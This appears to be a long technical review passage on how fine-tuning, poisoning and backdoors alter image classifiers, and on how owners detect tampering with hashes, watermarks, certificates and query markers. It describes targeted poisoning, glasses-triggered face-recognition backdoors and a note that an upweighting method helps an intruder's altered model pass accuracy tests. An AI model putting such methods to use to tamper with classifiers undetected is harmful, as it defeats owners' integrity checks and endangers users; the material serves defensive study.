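Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that training only the last layer can be an advantage. They added a new last layer to pretrained networks, then trained either that layer alone or the whole network. On test images like the training images, training the whole network averaged 85.1% accuracy, against 82.9% for training the last layer alone. But on images from a different source, training the whole network averaged only 59.3%, against 66.2%.

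A network with three weights shows the mechanism. Its output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to the correct value of 1, but the new output weight v starts at 0.5. The only training example is the input (1, 0), whose correct output is 1.

If only v can change, it rises to 1, and the network is correct everywhere. If all three weights can change, b₂ stays at 1, because its gradient is proportional to x₂, which is zero. The other two weights rise until their product is 1. With very small steps, they stop at v = 0.83 and b₁ = 1.20. The network then gives the right answer for (1, 0) but gives 0.83 instead of 1 for (0, 1). Training has stretched the features in the direction of the example but not in the other direction, which Kumar and colleagues call distortion.

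The distortion in this example comes from the bad starting value of v. If v starts at 1, there is no error and training changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the last layer first and then the whole network, which gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of test image, 85.7% and 68.9%. Someone who tampers with a digit classifier normally keeps its trained output layer, so this kind of distortion should be much weaker.

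Freezing layers also limits what the network can learn. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it reached 71.67% accuracy if they trained every layer, but only 49.77% if they trained just the output layer and the layer holding the watermark. A network without a watermark had almost the same gap (72.17% and 49.74%), so the watermark wasn't the cause. Features that separate ten classes are probably too coarse for 100. The gap was only about five points when they fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10.

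Yao and colleagues didn't measure the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show how much the old skill would suffer from training each set of layers. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* by fine-tuning ImageNet-trained networks on six other image datasets, then testing them on ImageNet again.

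| Network | Layers trained | ImageNet accuracy (%) | New-task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 69.76 | |
| | Last only | 69.76 | 73.57 |
| | All | 19.58 | 89.07 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 79.02 | |
| | Last only | 79.02 | 76.45 |
| | All | 36.91 | 91.78 |

The test setup guarantees the perfect score for training only the last layer. Sanyal and colleagues gave each new task its own output layer and put the original one back for the ImageNet test, so none of the tested weights had changed. They also restored the batch normalisation, so the losses in the other rows come from changes to the remaining weights.

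An attacker who keeps the same ten digits has to change the output layer that the owner's users rely on, which can do a lot of damage. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, a 2026 paper on adding classes to an object detector, changing the class-scoring layer without safeguards lowered the standard detection score on the old classes by 7.6 to 38.0 points. With safeguards, the score fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

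### Which weights, and how many

Training fewer weights doesn't guarantee less damage. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* also tests CLIP after training it on 16 images per class for half the classes in each dataset. On the other half, LoRA reduced CLIP's average accuracy from 64.1% to 35.0%, even though it trains relatively few weights. Training only the weights that rescale signals between layers instead raised that accuracy from 64.1% to 74.8%, but accuracy on the trained classes was lower than with LoRA, at 79.3% compared with 87.1%.

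*Least but not Last* (2026) found that the damage also depends on which parts of a layer's weights are trained. It splits each weight matrix into components, ordered from largest to smallest, and trains 32 at a time. When a vision transformer trained on ImageNet learned another set of photographs to high accuracy, it forgot the most if the largest or smallest components were trained, and less if the trained components came from the middle of the range. This fits the earlier formula, in which forgetting depends on the direction the weights move in as well as the distance.

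### Where the new images come from

A classifier makes few errors on new images from the original source, so fine-tuning on them does damage mainly because the sample is small and the optimiser takes large steps even when there are few errors to correct. Le Merrer and Trédan used 300 new digits from the original source, and none of their networks lost more than 1.33 points of accuracy.

Images from a shifted source have the same labels but look different, like digits from a scanner with poor contrast. The classifier's errors on these images have a common cause, so their gradients add up instead of cancelling, however many images there are. The classifier adapts to the shift but may get worse on images that resemble neither the old data nor the new.

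In one case, Kumar and colleagues measured a loss of this sort by training networks on sketches and testing them on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. Networks with every layer trained got 55.5% right, compared with 79.7% for those with only the last layer trained. When the test images were a close imitation of the training set, training every layer did better, with 92.3% right compared with 82.7%.

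*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that training a few neighbouring layers could beat training the whole network, but the best layers to train depended on the type of distribution shift. If images change at the pixel level, for example, adjusting the first layer may be enough, and updating the others on a small sample only risks overfitting.

A new task changes the labels as well. Sanyal and colleagues' table reports losses from fine-tuning on a new task of 50 points for ResNet-18 and 42 for ResNet-50. These losses are far larger than any in the 300-digit experiment, but those runs also used much more data, so the change of task can't account for the whole difference.

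Even on a new task, the damage depends on which examples count most in training. Sanyal and colleagues weighted each new image by exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the original model's loss on that image and τ is the median of those losses. An image with the median loss counts 0.37 times as much as one with zero loss, and an image with five times the median loss counts less than 0.01 times as much. The gradient therefore comes mainly from images that require little change to the model. With this weighting, ResNet-18 kept 65.21% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 19.58% without it, but its accuracy on the new tasks was about five points lower.

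The method needs only the model and the new images, so it is available both to a developer who has lost the original training data and to an intruder who never had that data and wants the altered classifier to keep passing the owner's accuracy tests.

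## What else changes when accuracy barely moves?

Fine-tuning can change many of a classifier's predictions without changing its accuracy, as long as it corrects as many as it makes wrong. Accuracy also averages over all classes and doesn't measure the classifier's confidence.

### Counting label flips

The flip rate, as before, is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. An owner who knows the correct labels can sort these label flips further. Some go from right to wrong (a share a of all the images), some from wrong to right (b), and some from one wrong label to another (c). Then

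change in accuracy = b − a

flip rate = a + b + c.

No share can be negative, so the flip rate is always at least as large as the change in accuracy, whether accuracy rose or fell. *TIVS* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, uses the first equation to show how predictions can change while accuracy stays the same.

Take the digit-reading MLP from *TamperNN*, which made 151 mistakes on 10,000 test images, and suppose that a modified version gives these results:

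| Original label | Modified label | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9,759 |
| Right | Wrong | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | 90 |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 20 |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 41 |

The original and modified versions each make 151 mistakes, so both score 98.49%. But they label 200 images (2%) differently, and the modified version mislabels 90 images that the original got right.

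The flip rate also can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because they can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong. With these two limits, we can estimate only roughly how many predictions changed from the accuracy figures in *TamperNN*. After fine-tuning on 300 images, the MLP went from 151 mistakes to 246, so between 95 and 397 labels flipped. For the CNN, the range is 133 to 269. The recurrent network lost the least accuracy, with only two more mistakes than before, but anywhere from 2 to 164 of its labels could have flipped, so it may have changed more labels than the CNN.

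Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, counted flips on real photographs, although the modification was quantization to 8 bits, not fine-tuning. In one conversion of a ResNet-50, accuracy on 7,854 photographs fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but 4.07% of the labels flipped, or about 320. The conversion corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114, so the other 104 or so must have gone from one wrong label to another. Those flips don't affect accuracy, but they can matter, because misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign is worse than misreading it as a give-way sign.

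### Churn and negative flips

Developers ran into this problem during ordinary maintenance, without an attacker. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) named the expected share of predictions that differ between two versions of a classifier "churn". *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines it for models trained one after the other on modified data, which includes fine-tuning. Churn is the same quantity as the flip rate, and Le Merrer and Trédan also use it to measure the difference between two models.

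An owner can measure churn without labels by running both versions on a very large collection of inputs and seeing where they disagree. The owner needs labels only for those inputs, and only to find out which version is better.

The number of labels needed to show that the new version is better depends on the churn. In Cormier and colleagues' example, accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. In the best case, the new version keeps every correct prediction and fixes another 1%, so churn is 1%. Every flip is an improvement, and labelling ten of them is enough to show a statistically significant gain. In the worst case, the new version corrects all of the old version's errors, which are 10% of inputs, but gets wrong another 9% that the old version got right, so churn is 19%. Only 10 in 19 flips are improvements, and somebody has to label almost 1,000 flips to be confident that the new version is better.

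Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, focused on changes from right to wrong, which they call negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that change this way (a in the equations above). Two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, yet disagreed on 10.4% of the test photographs. If those disagreements were split evenly between new errors and corrections, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the photographs without raising accuracy.

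Fine-tuning causes only slightly fewer negative flips than training from scratch, even though it starts from the old weights. Yan and colleagues trained a network on half of the ImageNet images in each class, then fine-tuned it on the full set. Its error rate fell from 28.58% to 24.92%, but it made new errors (negative flips) on 3.28% of the test images. It must therefore have corrected 6.94% of them, or about two for every new error. A network trained from scratch on the full set had a negative flip rate of 3.98%. Both runs used about 1.3 million images, so the rates don't carry over to a run on 300.

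Developers can reduce the harm. Yan and colleagues added a loss term that penalises departures from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images the old model got right. In the fine-tuning experiment, this reduced negative flips to 2.39%, with almost the same final error rate.

Adding new classes causes more negative flips. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) added classes to ResNet-18 classifiers and tested them on the original classes. On ImageNet, the error rate on those classes rose only from 25.55% to 28.40%, but the negative flip rate was 9.15%. On CIFAR-100, the negative flip rate was 14.04%.

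The highest churn comes from small training sets. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks from scratch on different random resamples of each of nine chemistry datasets, which had between 304 and 4,658 training examples. On average, two networks trained on resamples of the same dataset differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples. A laboratory that used these predictions to choose which molecules to make would choose quite different ones after each retraining.

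Fine-tuning should normally flip fewer labels than retraining from scratch, because the fine-tuned network starts from the original's weights. Consistent with this, the mild fine-tuning runs by Yin and colleagues flipped between 0.06% of labels on digits and about 6% on CIFAR-100.

### Which labels flip

Small modifications mostly flip images with a small margin, which is the gap between an image's two highest scores.

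Rane gives a typical case. The original ResNet-50 labelled a photograph a golden retriever, with a probability of 0.14 against 0.12 for cocker spaniel. After an 8-bit conversion, the label changed to cocker spaniel, with a probability of 0.16 against 0.12 for golden retriever. In a small vision transformer, 84% of the label changes from one conversion occurred in the 10% of images with the smallest margins.

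The pattern weakened when a conversion seriously damaged the network. On two networks designed for phones, accuracy fell by between 2.6 and 84 points, and many confident predictions flipped as well. A small margin also doesn't reliably mean that a label will flip. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tended to occur on images with high uncertainty, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate those images from the rest.

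Ricci and colleagues use margins to explain the damage from adding classes. More classes have to share the same space, so the margins of the old classes shrink, and a boundary shift that was once too small to affect a prediction can now make it wrong.

### Damage to a few classes

Overall accuracy can barely change while accuracy on one class falls sharply. The MLP in *TamperNN* made 95 more mistakes after fine-tuning. If those were spread evenly, about one more image in a hundred would be mislabeled for each digit. If they were all 5s, which make up roughly a tenth of the test set, about one 5 in ten would newly be mislabeled. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, mislabeling every image of one class lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

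Rare classes are especially likely to lose accuracy. *LIFT+* (2025) studied datasets in which some classes have many training examples and others very few. Fine-tuning the whole network improved accuracy on the common classes but reduced it so severely on the rare ones that overall accuracy was lower than after training only the output layer.

Fine-tuning can do even more damage to classes that are missing from the new data. Suppose the 300 new images show only the digits 0 to 4. The correct probability for each of the digits 5 to 9 is then zero on every image, so their errors are always positive and the updates keep pushing their scores down. Take an image of an 8 that originally scored 4.0 for class 8 and 2.5 for class 3. If fine-tuning lowers the scores of all the missing digits by 2, class 8 drops to 2.0, below class 3, and the label becomes 3.

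The network may still be able to tell an 8 from a 3, and adding 2 back to the scores of the missing digits would restore the right label. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) similarly found that fine-tuning on a subset of the classes often improved a network's ability to recognise the other classes, provided that the logits were well calibrated to a common scale. This helps a developer who can correct the scores before release, but not the users of a deployed model that somebody else has retrained, because they get the uncorrected label.

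### Confidence can change without any flips

Doubling every logit keeps the scores in the same order, so the labels stay the same, but it changes all the probabilities. In the earlier example, the logits for 3, 5 and 8 were 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, which gave the 5 a probability of 0.69. Doubling them raises that probability to 0.90.

This matters wherever a system acts on the probability. Suppose a form-reading service sends any digit with a probability below 0.8 to a human clerk. Before the change, the clerk would have checked this image. Afterwards, the service automatically accepts it as a 5, and nobody catches the mistake if the writer meant a 3. The service makes more errors even though the classifier's test accuracy is unchanged.

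A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should correctly label about 70% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.7. Fine-tuning can worsen calibration even after accuracy has stopped changing. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracked the image classifier CLIP through a fine-tuning run and found that, in the later epochs, calibration error rose markedly while accuracy on the classes in the training data hardly moved. Fine-tuning sometimes made CLIP underconfident, but the worst miscalibration shown was overconfidence.

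*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found a similar split between accuracy and confidence in a language model that answered multiple-choice questions. When the training questions mostly covered facts the model already knew, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. With unfamiliar facts, accuracy and confidence rose together.

Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, even on images the classifier already labels correctly, so fine-tuning can keep raising its confidence. A digit classifier that is right on more than 98% of the new images is much like the language model with familiar facts, and its confidence may well grow faster than its accuracy.

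The size of the new dataset also affects how far a model's confidence scores can be trusted. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found significant differences between models fine-tuned on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. A single extra epoch could also make a considerable difference. An owner who sets a confidence cut-off such as 0.8 on the original model therefore can't assume it still suits a retrained one.

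### Flip rates after three modifications

Most of the studies so far looked at honest updates. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, compared fine-tuning with deliberate attacks. They trained three architectures (ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) separately on CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and ImageNet. For each of the nine combinations, they made five models with each type of modification, then checked 500 ordinary images for changed labels. The table gives the averages.

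| Modification | Flip rate on ordinary images | Flips per 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.24% | 1.2 |
| Redirecting the prediction for one chosen image | 0.86% | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning all layers on data with a backdoor | 6.44% | 32.2 |

The 0.24% is so low partly because Hoque and colleagues stopped fine-tuning as soon as the label of a probe image changed, or after 5,000 steps if none did. An ordinary run that continues past the first label change could flip many more.

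The attack on a single image was meant to leave all other predictions unchanged, and it mostly did. But the classifier scores the two classes involved with the same weights for every image, so changing the prediction for one image also changed the predictions for nearly 1% of the others.

The backdoored models had to stay within three points of their original accuracy on ordinary images. Even if accuracy changed by the full three points, at least 3.44 of the 6.44 points of flipped predictions would not show up in it, because they cancelled out or went from one wrong label to another. An owner who compared only accuracy would miss more than half of the flips.

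The 27-fold difference in collateral damage can't be attributed to malicious data alone, because the last-layer runs changed few weights and stopped early, while the backdoor runs changed the whole network. Daga and Ramu used only honest data and still found a difference between the two kinds of training. Little changed from one epoch to the next while they trained only the new output layer, but once they trained the whole network, images it had classified correctly could be misclassified. A fair comparison would train the same layers for the same number of steps, once on honest data and once on backdoored data.

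The training-based modifications also each used 5,000 training examples rather than a few hundred. The averages cover datasets with very different numbers of classes, so they are a poor guide to the effect on a ten-class digit classifier.

### Data chosen to cause a particular error

Fine-tuning a classifier on random, correctly labelled images flips some of its predicted labels, but nobody chooses which ones. The new mistakes depend on which images were in the sample and which others were near a decision boundary, so they may be harmful without serving anyone's purpose.

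An attacker can choose data that pushes the weights in a consistent direction. If the classifier gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.995, the error is 0.005. If the attacker gives the same image a wrong label, the error is close to 1, about 200 times as large. A few mislabeled images can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones, and their effects add up if they all have the same wrong label.

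He and colleagues reproduced two targeted attacks of this type on a CNN that recognised more than 40 kinds of German traffic sign with 95.6% accuracy. One attack aimed to make the classifier misread stop signs as anything else, and it succeeded for 98.6% of them. The other aimed to make it read stop signs as a 100 km/h speed limit, and it succeeded for 87.3%. He and colleagues describe the accuracy on all other signs as unchanged.

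Fine-tuning that makes a classifier misread nearly all stop signs would hardly change its overall accuracy. With 40 equally common classes, stop signs make up 2.5% of the images, so accuracy would fall by less than 2.5 points. The CNN in *TamperNN* lost 1.33 points from fine-tuning on random digits with correct labels. An owner who looked only at overall accuracy could easily mistake the stop-sign failure for a slightly larger loss of the same kind, with a few more scattered mistakes.

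Checking accuracy class by class would expose the stop-sign attack, because the owner's test set contains stop signs. The same check would probably miss an attack on a single image, such as one person's photograph, unless that image were in the test set.

### Backdoors

In a face-recognition system, the trigger for a backdoor could be a particular pair of glasses. The system labels people without the glasses as usual but identifies anyone wearing them as somebody else, possibly a person with access to a locked building.

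He et al. tested a backdoor in VGG-Face, a face-recognition network with an original accuracy of 74.8%. The modified network misclassified every face that carried the trigger. Le Merrer and Trédan discuss a version of VGG-Face with the same type of backdoor. Its creators published it for download alongside the original and reported an average accuracy loss of only 2.35% on the original test data.

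An ideal backdoor would not flip any labels on ordinary images. The 6.44% that Hoque and colleagues measured shows that real ones can fall well short of this, even when the attacker keeps accuracy within a few points of the original. But the owner can learn little about the backdoor itself from these flips, which are only a by-product. Ordinary photographs don't contain the trigger, so a larger test set measures the flips more precisely but still doesn't test the behaviour the attacker wanted.

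A flip rate depends on the inputs used to measure it. For a backdoored face classifier, it can be a few per cent on the owner's test photographs and close to 100% on photographs of people wearing the glasses that trigger the backdoor.

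## Can the owner detect the change?

An owner who can read the deployed weights can detect any change, however small, by comparing hashes. Methods that rely on queries detect small changes less easily than large ones. An owner who can't read the weights has to trust the host to report the hash honestly. Remote attestation, in which a device answers a challenge about its own software, makes it harder for the host to lie, but Le Merrer and Trédan point out that both sides need to set up a system for it beforehand.

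A mismatched hash also doesn't show what changed. If the owner has both sets of weights, subtracting one from the other shows which layers changed and by how much. If only the last layer of the MLP were fine-tuned, all but 5,130 of the differences would be exactly zero.

### A watermark that breaks

Abuadbba and colleagues designed DeepiSign to keep the integrity check inside the model, because a separate hash or signature can get lost and the owner needs one for every model. DeepiSign hides a secret message and the message's hash in the weights.

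DeepiSign first applies a wavelet transform to each hidden layer, which splits the weights into 32 bands, from coarse patterns to fine detail. It leaves the 16 coarse bands unchanged because they contain most of the information needed to rebuild the weights. In the fine bands, it overwrites the last two binary digits of selected numbers with the hidden bits, then reverses the transform. A random vector, known only to authorised checkers, determines where the bits go. Each layer holds 8,192 hidden bits, or about one kilobyte.

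To check the model, the owner extracts the message and the hash, hashes the extracted message, and compares the result with the extracted hash. Embedding the bits did not lower ResNet-18's accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Overwriting three digits instead of two lowered accuracy by between 0.02 and 0.08 percentage points.

Before fine-tuning, every hidden bit was correct. Afterwards, between 54% and 71% were wrong, depending on the dataset and the network. Random guessing would get about half wrong, so the hidden data was no longer readable. Small changes to the stored numbers can push the error rate above 50%. For example, increasing a number by one unit in its last place changes the binary endings 00, 01, 10 and 11 to 01, 10, 11 and 00, which makes six of the eight bits wrong.

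Reading the mark requires the weights, so DeepiSign is useful in much the same situations as a hash. Abuadbba and colleagues assume that the provider and customer are both honest and that an outsider did the tampering. The hidden hash covers only the secret message, so an intact mark is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged than a matching hash of the whole file.

### Certificates for permitted updates

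Hashes and fragile watermarks are too strict for an owner who has allowed the host to adapt the model within limits. Semi-fragile watermarks are designed to tolerate routine changes by using less sensitive inputs. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) propose a more exact method, which certifies that an update stayed within a stated limit.

The owner and the host each publish a commitment, a cryptographic seal that fixes a set of weights without showing them. The host then supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This lets a checker confirm that the difference Δ between the two sealed sets obeys the limit, without learning anything else about the weights. For each layer, the limit can apply to one of three quantities:

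- the norm, √(ΣΔᵢ²), which measures how far the weights moved overall
- the rank, which is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to Δ
- the sparsity, which is the number of weights that changed

The sparsity check covers millions of weights with a short proof. The host commits to a list Δ′ of at most k changes. The checker draws a random number rᵢ for every weight, and the host proves that Σrᵢ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ) equals Σrᵢ Δ′ᵢ. If the host also changed a weight that isn't on the list, the two totals match with a probability of only 1/q, where q is the size of the number system. Cryptographers choose a q so large that this never happens in practice. The rank check is similar, but compares two polynomials at a random point.

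In tests, these checks rejected all 500 rank-16 updates labelled as rank 8, and all 500 updates that changed 500 weights when the limit was 100. Shang and colleagues also certified a version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with LoRA at rank 8. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and about 10 milliseconds to check, and it was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of differences. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so the timings are only a rough guide.

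The norm check is less well supported. It multiplies each weight's change by a random +1 or −1 and adds up the results. It does this 40 times and rejects the update if any total exceeds a threshold. The paper's formula, with the error allowance used in its tests, sets the threshold at 4.4 times the permitted norm ε. An update of norm 1.5ε, spread evenly over the weights, would cross that threshold in only about 13% of checks, yet Shang and colleagues report that the check rejected 498 of 500 such updates. Their proof sketch needs a lower bound on how often the totals are large, but it uses an upper bound. With the published formula, the check would reliably reject only updates with a norm of about 2.7ε or more.

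Ordinary fine-tuning will often need the norm check. Under the plain update rule, each training image contributes one column-times-row product, so a step on ten images changes a layer of the MLP by a matrix of rank at most ten. RMSprop rescales every weight separately, which usually destroys this low-rank structure. If the run trains every weight, the change isn't sparse either. Shang and colleagues also prove that if the host may change a fixed share of the weights arbitrarily, any proof that remains secure against unlimited computing power must grow in proportion to the size of the model.

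Even a perfect certificate covers only the weights, not the predictions. Ten RMSprop updates at the default learning rate can move each weight by about 0.017. Across the 262,144 weights between the MLP's two hidden layers, the total change can have a norm of up to 8.7. A limit that allows this change also allows someone to change a single weight by 8.7, with very different effects. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful update can stay within the limits and recommend also testing the model's behaviour. The certificate also doesn't show that the service uses the sealed weights to answer its users.

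A certificate could still help with the kind of contract described earlier, in which the owner lets a host retrain certain layers. It could confirm that the other layers stayed the same, but not that the host used the agreed images or met the agreed accuracy.

### How many queries does the owner need?

Without access to the weights, the owner has to detect changes by querying the model with inputs called markers. A changed label on one marker is enough to show that the model has changed, so the question is how many markers to send.

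Let p be the probability that a marker's label flips after the tampering. If the flips are independent, the probability that none of s markers flips is (1 − p)ˢ, so the probability of detecting the change is

c = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

To reach a chosen confidence c, the owner needs (1 − p)ˢ ≤ 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives s log(1 − p) ≤ log(1 − c). Since log(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

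s ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

Detecting the change with 99% confidence requires seven markers if the flip rate is 50% and 459 if it is 1%. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 6 and 458, which fall just short of 99%.) When the flip rate p is small, the required number of markers is about 4.6/p, so doubling the flip rate halves it.

The owner doesn't know p in advance, because it depends on what the attacker did. The owner can estimate it by fine-tuning several copies of the original model, with different data and learning rates, and measuring the fraction of markers that flip in each. Using the lowest fraction is safer than using the average.

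### TamperNN's four kinds of marker

Le Merrer and Trédan compared four ways of choosing markers for digit classifiers. The simplest uses random test images. These mostly lie well inside their class, so few of them change label when the model is modified.

Their second method sets each of the 784 pixels to black or white at random, producing images that look like television static. Training constrains the decision boundaries near real digits, because errors there raise the loss. Far from any digit, the boundaries can move without affecting accuracy, and random images may reveal that movement. The method requires no knowledge of the model beyond its input size.

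The third method is the weight-noise test described earlier, and its markers are the test images whose labels change under the noise. The owner hopes these images will also be sensitive to real tampering.

The fourth method moves test images just across a boundary. It uses the pixel changes described earlier, with ε as the size of the change:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Attackers use the same formula with a large ε to fool classifiers. Le Merrer and Trédan instead chose values of ε just large enough to produce the markers they needed, so that the altered images would stay close to the boundary.

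The modified networks were tested on 100 markers of each kind, and the experiment was repeated ten times. Fine-tuning the MLP on 300 images changed its predicted label for about half of the weight-noise markers and about 1 in 100 random test images. At those rates, an owner would need seven weight-noise markers or 459 random test images to detect the change with 99% confidence.

The low rate for test images fits the accuracy figures, which imply that between 95 and 397 of the 10,000 test labels changed. About 50 of those changes were among the 100 weight-noise markers, so 1% of the test images accounted for between about an eighth and a half of the changes.

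Weight noise worked best on the MLP but was the weakest of the three special methods overall, especially on the recurrent network. The images moved across a boundary did best on average, followed by the random pixels. For example, watermarking the recurrent network added four mistakes in 10,000 and flipped none of the random test images, but it flipped 86% of the boundary images. This comparison favors the boundary images, though, because the owner inserts the watermark by training on slightly altered images, which resemble them.

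About 45% of the random-pixel markers flipped on a separate CNN with a backdoor, compared with 5% of ordinary test images. By the formula, querying the backdoored model with ten markers would have a 99.8% chance of detecting it, while ten test images would have only a 42% chance.

### Sensitive samples

He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, derive their markers from calculus. As in the one-step rule, the effect of a small weight change Δw on an output fᵢ depends on that output's gradient. The owner can't know Δw beforehand, so He and colleagues look for inputs with large gradients:

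S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ/∂W‖².

To make a marker, they start from a natural image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase S while keeping the image close to the original. W could include any of the weights, but they use only the last layer's because every attack they consider changes that layer. Each marker took 3.2 seconds to make.

One marker may not be enough to detect a change, because if a hidden unit outputs zero for an image, changing the weights that lead out of that unit does not affect the image's scores. He et al. therefore generate 500 markers and select a few that together activate as many units as possible. At each step, they add the marker that activates the most units not yet covered.

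The paper tests the markers on four modified networks: a face classifier with a backdoor, two traffic-sign classifiers that misread stop signs, and a compressed photograph classifier. Sets of three markers missed the backdoor and the stop-sign attacks in at most 0.01% of trials. The compressed network was harder to detect, and sets of eight markers missed it in 0.04% of trials. The paper's headline detection rate of more than 99.95% comes from these figures. The trials varied the choice of markers and apparently used one modified network per attack, so they show little about how detection varies between modified networks.

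### Markers where several classes tie

Large gradients don't guarantee that a label will flip, because the same class can still have the highest score. Other researchers therefore look directly for inputs near a decision boundary.

*Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) presents PublicCheck, a method that uses a generative model to convert an image into a compact code and back. PublicCheck alters the code until the classifier's label changes, then generates more images around that point to use as markers. Making the markers requires only the classifier's labels, not its weights. Wang and colleagues report detecting backdoored and compressed models with 100% accuracy within five queries.

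Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, look for points where more than two classes meet. Their method, IBSF, adjusts an image to maximise

−Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

over K chosen classes, where yᵢ is the probability of class i. With three or more classes, the sum is largest when each has a probability of 1/K.

A marker should detect tampering more often when more classes are nearly tied on it. Suppose K classes are almost exactly tied and tampering changes their scores randomly, favouring none. Each class is then equally likely to end up on top, so the label changes with probability (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. In CIFAR-10 tests of attacks that altered the prediction for one chosen image, a single marker detected the change 35.7% of the time at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10. These rates are lower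 than predicted, but they also rise with K.

Bai and colleagues also offer a proof that sensitivity increases with K, but their measure of sensitivity is positive even if the model hasn't changed. It measures how ambiguous an input is, not how likely its label is to flip. The proof also assumes that tampering changes each probability by zero on average, which fine-tuning on a batch with too many 5s would violate.

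The experiments are more convincing. With enough tied classes, five markers detected every kind of tampering tested, in every trial, on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. The attacks included backdoors, poisoning, compression and flipped bits in the stored weights, but not plain fine-tuning. The markers are also quick to make. For a small ResNet, each one took 0.17 seconds, compared with 1.32 seconds for a sensitive sample.

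Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, look for ties at which the scores are also large. By Hoque and colleagues' account, SDBF minimises

Var(z) − λ‖z‖,

where z is the list of the K highest logits. The first term makes the logits equal, the second makes them large, and λ sets the balance.

Large logits make a marker's label more sensitive to fine-tuning because the same relative change in the weights moves them further. Suppose one marker's top two logits are 10.0 and 9.9, and another's are 50.0 and 49.9. If fine-tuning reduces the leading class's output weights by 0.5%, its logit falls to 9.95 on the first marker, which keeps its label, and to 49.75 on the second, whose label flips. Bai and colleagues also spread the markers over different parts of the boundary, which should make their flips less dependent on one another.

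A fourth method trains a generator to produce the markers. In *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022) train the generator to make images that the classifier assigns to a secret list of labels. They also penalise the variance of the class probabilities, with a weight a, which pushes the probabilities closer to equal. At a = 1, fine-tuning ResNet-18 changed none of the 100 labels. At a = 100, it changed an average of 44%, and at a = 800, 74%. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned only the "last layer", but they count the final block of convolutional layers as part of it, and that block holds most of ResNet-18's weights. These rates are therefore not comparable with those from fine-tuning the output layer alone.

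### A comparison on last-layer fine-tuning

Hoque and colleagues tested five of these methods on the modified models described earlier, using 500 markers per method for each of their nine combinations of network and dataset. The fifth method, MiSentry, trains markers so that the original model labels them differently from a set of altered copies. The table gives the average flip rates and the number of queries that the formula implies for 99% confidence.

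| Inputs | Flip rate, last layer fine-tuned | Queries | Flip rate, backdoor | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 21.36% | 20 | 79.42% | 3 |
| IBSF | 15.47% | 28 | 76.25% | 4 |
| PublicCheck | 2.46% | 185 | 49.76% | 7 |
| MiSentry | 0.50% | 919 | 38.71% | 10 |
| Ordinary images | 0.24% | 1,917 | 6.44% | 70 |
| Sensitive samples | 0.01% | about 46,000 | 30.61% | 13 |

SDBF and IBSF perform best by a wide margin. Detecting the change in the fine-tuned models takes about one-hundredth as many queries with SDBF as with ordinary images. The advantage is smaller for backdoors because retraining the whole network also changes the labels of many more ordinary images.

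The early stop described above made this a demanding test. Hoque and colleagues used the official IBSF code but had to write their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry, which may not perform exactly like the originals.

The query counts are also optimistic, because each flip rate is an average over 45 modified models. If SDBF's rate were 42.72% on half of the models and zero on the rest, the average would still be 21.36%, but 20 queries would reveal the change in only half of the models, and sending more wouldn't help. Real differences are unlikely to be that extreme, but any variation between models lowers the average chance of detection below the formula's 99%, and so do markers that tend to flip together.

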